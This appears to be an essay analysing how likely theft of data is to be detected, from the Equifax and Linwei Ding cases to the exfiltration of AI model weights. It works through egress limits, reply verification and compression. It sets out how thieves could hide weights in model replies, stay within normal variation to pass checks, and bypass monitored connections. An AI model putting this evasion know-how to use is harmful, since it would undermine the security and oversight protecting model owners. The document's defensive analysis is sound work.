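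Intruders began attacking Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, on 13 May 2017 through a website where consumers could dispute errors in their records. They found a file of unencrypted passwords, used it to get into other databases, and located unencrypted personal data 265 times. Equifax had a device to inspect the traffic, but it had been inactive for 19 months because a security certificate had expired, according to a congressional report described by SecurityWeek.

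Equifax renewed the certificate on 29 July, 77 days after the attack began, and only then identified suspicious traffic involving an address in China. The company had become better able to see the intruders, and there is no sign that they had suddenly begun taking more data. This fits the caveat Bejtlich attached to his remark, that detection depends on visibility. For those 77 days, h was close to zero for this kind of monitoring, regardless of how fast the intruders took data or how much they took.

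Mandiant observed APT1, a Chinese army unit, taking 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months. That averages about 21 gigabytes a day, or 2 megabits a second, which is less than a typical high-definition video stream needs. The real transfers may have come in bursts, but a steady flow at that rate would be easy to miss in a large company's traffic. With a hazard of 0.2 per terabyte, a theft of that size would have a 27% chance of escaping notice, so the organisation's true hazard was probably lower, although one case isn't enough to establish that.

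Mandiant doesn't name the organisation. In a trend report from the same period, Mandiant wrote that companies generally lacked tools suited to detecting advanced intruders. They had spent millions on software and network monitoring that mostly recognised common worms and other mass-market attacks. Advanced intruders used malicious software to get in, then switched to legitimate credentials to move around, gather the data and send it out.

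Many victims couldn't tell afterwards how much they had lost. Securosis' *Mandiant Verifies, but Don’t Expect the Floodgates to Open* cites a company in a wholesale industry from which APT1 took "an unknown number of files" over two and a half years. If nobody can measure a theft in hindsight, probably nobody could have measured it as it happened. The known totals may therefore come disproportionately from organisations that kept better records.

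### Linwei Ding's gradual theft from Google

Google kept detailed records but still missed a year-long theft. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, uploaded confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023, according to the indictment in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024). Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and later more than 1,000. The files described hardware and software for training models, but Ding was not accused of taking any model's weights.

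Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads from the start, but the company had no alert that picked them out. The software that tracks uploads and downloads from the company's devices records six million events a day, according to The Wire China's account of the trial. Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day, or about one in 46,000 events if each file counts as one.

Google did notice a later, smaller batch of 66 files in December 2023, apparently because of their contents rather than their number. Some contained information about employees, which made the security team suspect that Ding was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video, Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted the files, and the investigator closed the case. A review of his earlier uploads would probably have exposed the whole theft, but Google reviewed them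 only at the end of the month, after someone outside the company reported that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing.

Google had another chance to detect the theft. The indictment describes a system that would raise an alert if an employee's badge and network address were in different places. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the discrepancy, so having a detection rule evidently does not guarantee a high h.

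A jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but upheld the other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

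The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That makes Google's failure to notice it more worrying, since a professional would presumably have been more careful.

But Ding's theft was also tiny in terms of data. He took more than 14,000 pages, which is about 0.2 gigabytes at the CIA task force's conversion rate of 11.6 million pages to 180 gigabytes. Many of the pages were screenshots, which take up more space than text, but even 50 times as much would be only 10 gigabytes. With a hazard of 0.2 per terabyte, a thief taking 10 gigabytes has a 99.8% chance of escaping detection. An alarm for large transfers would have been nearly useless against Ding, and his success is little evidence of whether Google would have noticed somebody taking several terabytes.

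## Which claim fits the theft of model weights

The files Linwei Ding took from Google probably totaled a few gigabytes at most, whereas a full copy of a large model's weights can take up several terabytes. That makes the intruder's dilemma more plausible for weights than for most things worth stealing. But the size helps the company only if thieves have to send the copy out through a connection that the company limits and monitors. The defender's dilemma better describes the other ways of getting a copy, and a company that runs a popular model has many of them to guard against.

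### What makes weights hard to steal

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) names two advantages for the defender. Weights are large, and the servers that run a model have the narrow, largely predictable job of multiplying matrices and sending out text. A model server that sends anything other than replies to customers is immediately suspicious.

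Thieves also need most of the file, so they have to stay hidden until the transfer is nearly finished. RAND warns against relying on this too much. Many models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts handle any given input, so perhaps 25% of the weights might already give a thief dangerous capabilities.

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before anyone can respond. One that takes days or weeks gives the security team time to step in, and one that takes months or years may yield a model no longer worth having. The company therefore aims to make fast thefts impossible. In one fast method they describe, 10,000 servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 3.6-terabyte model, that is 360 megabytes per server, far less than the 8 gigabytes that a federal agency's tools failed to detect in CISA's test.

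### What makes them hard to protect

According to Rinberg and colleagues, the attacker's main advantage is that customers expect to send the model an enormous number of requests. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. The company would then send its customers 3 terabytes a day in text alone, which is nearly a whole model's worth of data.

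Defenders also have many copies to guard. RAND lists five settings in which a company may have to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the service it offers the public, and the premises of another organisation that runs the model. A thief needs only one badly protected copy in any of these settings, however good the security is elsewhere. RAND therefore recommends storing weights in a few centrally managed places, where employees can't simply make another copy.

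Attackers may also get the weights through employees. RAND sets out five security levels, each meant to stop the attack class with the same number. At the third level, only 20 people may copy the weights. Suppose each person allowed to copy them has a 0.1% chance per year of selling a copy. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 63% with 1,000 such people and 2% with 20. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless very few people have access, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

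Under Anthropic's two-party control rule, an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires after a limited time. If a theft required two corrupt people out of the 20, and each decided independently, the chance of one would fall to about 0.02% a year. The real gain is smaller, because an honest colleague may approve a request that gives a false reason.

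Suppliers give intruders additional routes, which the company doesn't fully control. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that the weights can be no safer than the companies whose data centres hold them. (The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, sets Anthropic's security standards.) Anthropic requires partners that deploy its models to have security controls equivalent to its own, which answers the objection if the partners do have those controls.

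A more technical answer is confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts data only inside a sealed-off area that the machine's owner can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it is important. But in 2024, the versions available for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks by people with access to the machines, such as data centre staff.

Finally, a company can't recall a stolen model the way it can change a stolen password. By 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The part of the defender's dilemma that fits weights best is that a single successful theft is enough, even after years of successful defense.

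Brown and colleagues tested a partial remedy, a forensic watermark. The owner makes small changes to the weights that record where and when each copy was in use. If a stolen copy turns up, the record shows which server it came from. The watermark survived a short period of further training, but they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. It could help the company find the security flaw and take the thieves to court, but it wouldn't get the model back.

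### Egress limits

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a network or data centre in a given time. It is appealing because it doesn't depend on recognising an intruder. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever their method.

RAND gives an example of such a limit at each of its top three levels. The table applies these limits to a 3.6-terabyte model. The last column is for a case in which the thieves first compress the file 32-fold, a level Brown and colleagues call extreme.

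| Security level | RAND's example of a limit | Time to send the full file | Time after 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% of the weights' size per year, for researchers who run their own code on the weights | 100 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 5% per year, for all connections from a protected site | 20 years | 7.5 months |
| 5 | 50 GB per month from an isolated network | 6 years | 2.3 months |

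The fifth level looks the weakest here, but it also includes the other levels' measures and requires several people to approve anything that leaves the isolated network. RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet achieve that level.

The company also has to cap the total output, not just each person's share. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each receive 1 gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 accounts. Together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 17% of this model, well above the 1% in RAND's own example.

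A public service is much harder to limit. A limit of five per cent of the model per year allows about half a gigabyte of output a day, but the service that Brown and colleagues imagine sends out 3 terabytes of text a day. RAND applies the limit to each protected site separately, so the company could stay within it by dividing its customers among 6,000 sites, each with its own copy of the weights and about 16,000 users. If every user also received one image a day, each site could serve only about 320 users.

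Dividing the service this way also weakens the protection. The 6,000 limits together would allow 300 full copies to leave each year, so thieves who controlled every site could assemble one in little more than a day. The limits work only if breaking into one site doesn't give thieves access to the others, but sites that run the same software share its flaws.

This arithmetic may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed about the limits. Some thought a company could adopt them without much effect on legitimate use and called them incredibly useful. Others thought them ineffective and very harmful to customers. Each view seems reasonable for some systems. A research server that mostly returns short results can have a tight limit, while a service that produces video for millions of people can't.

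In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on data leaving the secure environments that hold its weights. They were among more than 100 security measures it adopted for a model that might have needed stronger protection. Anthropic says its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough to make it very hard for thieves to get the weights out undetected, even after breaking into much of the rest of its network.

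Anthropic's longer report from the same month describes the limits as an experimental control. Early on, they made engineers find out how data was leaving the company's internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intruders. The report also mentions moving the weights to networks with no outside connection as a possible further step. It says these measures were not meant to stop nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic planned to tighten the limits over time, so its 2025 account is a poor guide to how strict they are now.

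### How long a hidden theft would take

Brown and colleagues calculate how long thieves would need to get the weights past a company that inspects its outgoing traffic. The thieves already control a server that runs the model and can read its weights. They can't just send the file, because the company checks that everything leaving the server looks like a normal reply. So they hide pieces of it in replies to customer accounts they control. The number of days they need is:

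T = (M × c) / (E × N × f)

- M is the size of the weights in bits.
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression.
- E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts the thieves control.
- f is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data.

As before, h is the daily chance of detection, so the thieves finish unnoticed with probability (1 − h)^T. Brown and colleagues set h at 0.1%.

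Their example is a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, the same 3.6 terabytes as before. They give the thieves 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of all users, on the assumption that a larger number would attract attention. Each account receives 240,000 bits of text a day, and a tenth of that can carry hidden data:

240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10^9 bits a day, or 0.6 gigabytes

2.88 × 10^13 / (4.8 × 10^9) = 6,000 days

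That is more than 16 years, and the thieves' chance of going unnoticed the whole time is 0.999^6000, or 0.2%. If they compress the weights 32-fold, they need 188 days and succeed 83% of the time. The next table adds a service that also sends each user one image a day, and a company that is ten times as likely to notice the theft.

| What the service sends | Compression | Days needed | Success if h = 0.1% | Success if h = 1% |
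|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 6,000 | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| Text | 32-fold | 188 | 83% | 15% |
| Text and images | None | 118 | 89% | 31% |
| Text and images | 32-fold | 3.7 | 99.6% | 96% |

For text, the outcome depends heavily on compression and on how alert the company is. For images, the thieves have a good chance even without compression, unless the company notices far more than 0.1% of the time. A company that relies on the size of its weights to protect them should therefore avoid running the text model and the image generator behind the same fast connection. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model's servers from the servers that assemble the final output, so that only the language model's own output can leave its servers.

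### How far to trust the 83%

The value of h is a guess, and Brown and colleagues call it highly situational. A 0.1% daily chance of detection means that half of such thefts would go unnoticed for at least 693 days. Mandiant's median for espionage in 2025 was 122 days, which corresponds to an h of about 0.57%. At that rate, thieves who need 188 days succeed 34% of the time. The true h for a typical victim is probably lower, because the median leaves out intrusions that were never discovered. But an AI company that guards its weights closely ought to do better.

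The calculation also keeps h the same however much the thieves send, a limitation that Brown and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most for their hypothetical service with half an hour of video per user per day, where the thieves could hide about 23 terabytes a day and take the uncompressed model in under four hours. It is hard to believe that their daily risk would still be 0.1%, the same as for somebody who hides 0.6 gigabytes. If the risk rises with the amount sent, the fast thefts are much riskier than the table suggests, though compression still helps the thieves because they have less to send.

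The contrast between 0.2% and 83% exaggerates what compression adds, because the comparison starts from 16 bits per parameter. Some models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, already use 4, and RAND advised companies in 2024 to assume that thieves would take only 4 bits of each weight anyway. At 4 bits, the file starts at 0.9 terabytes, and the thieves need 1,500 days and succeed 22% of the time without any new technique.

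It is uncertain whether 32-fold compression would leave a large model usable. Brown and colleagues' method stores only an approximation of the weights, then repairs the damage with further training after the theft. A thief can use a lot of computation for this repair because the stolen copy, unlike an ordinary compressed model, doesn't have to run efficiently in its compressed form. The tests used two small models and a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

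| Model | Bits per parameter | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

Compressing a 16-bit model 32-fold leaves half a bit per parameter. The smaller model lost 8 points at slightly more than half a bit. The larger one lost 22 points, nearly half its advantage over guessing, at only about 10-fold compression. The comparison is a little unfair to the larger model, since it received only a twentieth as much repair training. A thief with plenty of chips could do more repair training, but a badly damaged copy of a leading model may be worth less than a good model that is free to download.

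Brown and colleagues think larger models may be easier to compress. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the approximation stayed close to the original weights down to 0.1 bits per parameter. They didn't fully test how well that compressed model performed, so this is a reason for concern but not yet a demonstration. RAND's rule of thumb, to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file, seems a sensible basis for planning. With tenfold compression, the theft in the text example would take 600 days, with a 55% chance of success if h is 0.1% and a 0.2% chance if h is 1%.

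The calculation starts after most of the intrusion is over. Suppose the thieves have a 63% chance of getting in, as in the earlier example, and face nine stages with a 10% chance of detection at each before they start sending data:

0.632 × 0.9^9 × 0.83 = 0.20

One campaign then succeeds about 20% of the time, or 4% if h is 1%. Even at 4%, thieves who run twenty campaigns have better than even odds of succeeding at least once. The calculation leaves out the chance that somebody notices the thieves compressing the weights, which takes computing work on the company's own servers.

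### Checking replies and shrinking them

A company can also reduce f, the share of its traffic that thieves can use. Rinberg and colleagues' method relies on a language model's replies being nearly reproducible. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random from a set of likely ones. A seed, a starting number that the company can record, determines the random choices. With the same model, prompt and seed, another computer should produce almost the same reply.

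In this scheme, a separate server reruns a random sample of past replies and compares the results. Uncompromised servers also produce small differences, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. The scheme flags any reply that differs by more than this, so thieves have to fit their data into these small differences.

This is close to an ideal setting for the intruder's dilemma, since every altered reply is another chance of detection. If the company rechecks 1% of replies and the thieves alter 1,000 of them beyond the normal range, the chance that it rechecks none of the altered ones is 0.004%. Thieves who stay within the normal range pass every check, so the scheme can only slow them down. On a model with 30 billion parameters, it cut the information they could hide to less than 0.5% of the total, which makes a theft at least 200 times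 slower than one that uses the whole reply.

Replacing the 10% in Brown and colleagues' example with 0.5% raises the time for the compressed text theft from 188 days to 3,750, or about ten years, by which time few people would want the model. The chance of success falls from 83% to 2%. This comparison is rough because the 0.5% and 10% figures measure slightly different things. The scheme also covers only text, so a service that sends images would need another way to check them.

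It also depends on nobody tampering with the checking server or the log of past replies, and on the thieves being unable to predict which replies the company will check. False positives could also be a problem. Rinberg and colleagues give the rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. A million checks would produce fewer than 10,000 false flags at the first rate and about 100 at the second. At least some of those flags would be useful, because the same check finds software faults.

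Another approach is to shrink the replies so that the company can set a tighter egress limit. In their 2026 paper, Rinberg and colleagues compress chatbot replies with a language model, which can predict most of the text. Common compression software reduced the replies to 77% of their original size, a language model to 18%, and a language model adapted to the topic to about 10%. All of these methods recover the exact text. Having the model rewrite its answers more briefly before compression reduced them to 3–4%, but the customer then received different wording.

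By my own standard of proof this would be the easiest defence to oversell.

The defender saves more than the thieves lose. In Brown and colleagues' example, a word takes up 48 bits and the thieves use 4.8 of them. Compressed to a tenth by this measure, a word needs about 2 bits. If the thieves could use all of those bits, the compressed theft would take 450 days instead of 188 and succeed 64% of the time at an h of 0.1%. If they could still use only a tenth, it would take 4,500 days and succeed 1% of the time. How many bits they could use probably depends on whether the company also checks the replies.

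Rinberg and colleagues also tested a far more extreme method. A small model drafts an answer and asks a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the larger model's server. On problems the small model had failed and the larger one could solve, the small model then got between 7% and 72% right, depending on the test. But much of that improvement came from the questioning itself. On one set of very hard exam questions, the small model got 7.9% right with the larger model's answers and 6.5% when it answered its own questions. The larger model was also given the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have with a real customer. Ordinary compression is therefore a more dependable basis for a tighter limit.

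### Routes that avoid the limit

None of this applies to a thief who doesn't use the monitored connection. At a gigabyte per second, an employee could copy 3.6 terabytes to a portable drive in an hour. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly leave out physical theft, uploads through a developer's laptop, and side channels, which are unintended signals such as a chip's timing or power use. Brown and colleagues likewise assume the thief can't plug in a drive.

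The thieves may also find a copy that the limit doesn't cover, perhaps on a research machine or at a customer's site. And the company sometimes has to move the whole file, for example to set up a new data centre. An intruder who can pass off a theft as one of these transfers can copy the file at the connection's full speed. RAND would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each transfer.

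The defender's dilemma describes these routes better, because informed thieves will look for the least watched copy, and tightening the limit further won't stop them. RAND makes the same point about all the attacks it lists, saying that spending more on software security doesn't make up for weak protection against break-ins or bribery.

RAND requires independent layers of security, with two at the third level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail, and testers attack each one separately. This guards against shared weaknesses that let one intruder evade many detectors. It is also expensive, and a layer that covers only the network doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

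A company can still leave a thief fewer ways to avoid the limit by keeping few copies of the weights, banning portable devices near them and letting researchers use the weights only through software that can't return the whole file. The intruder's dilemma therefore fits weight theft best at a company that has already closed most of the short routes.

### Secrets small enough to say aloud

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the methods used to train a model lack this natural "size defense". Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A 10,000-word description of a training method takes up about 60 kilobytes. At 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's example limits, sending it out would take nine minutes, while sending out a 3.6-terabyte model would take about 1,000 years.

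Such secrets are also harder to keep in one place. A company can keep weights on its servers and off its laptops, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could exploit some of the weaknesses this creates, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees. A thief who only needs to get one researcher to talk may never touch the company's network, in which case network monitoring won't detect the theft.

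The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is to divide the knowledge, so that no employee knows everything and one leak reveals only part of it. But strict divisions make it harder for researchers to combine ideas from several areas, which they often need to do.
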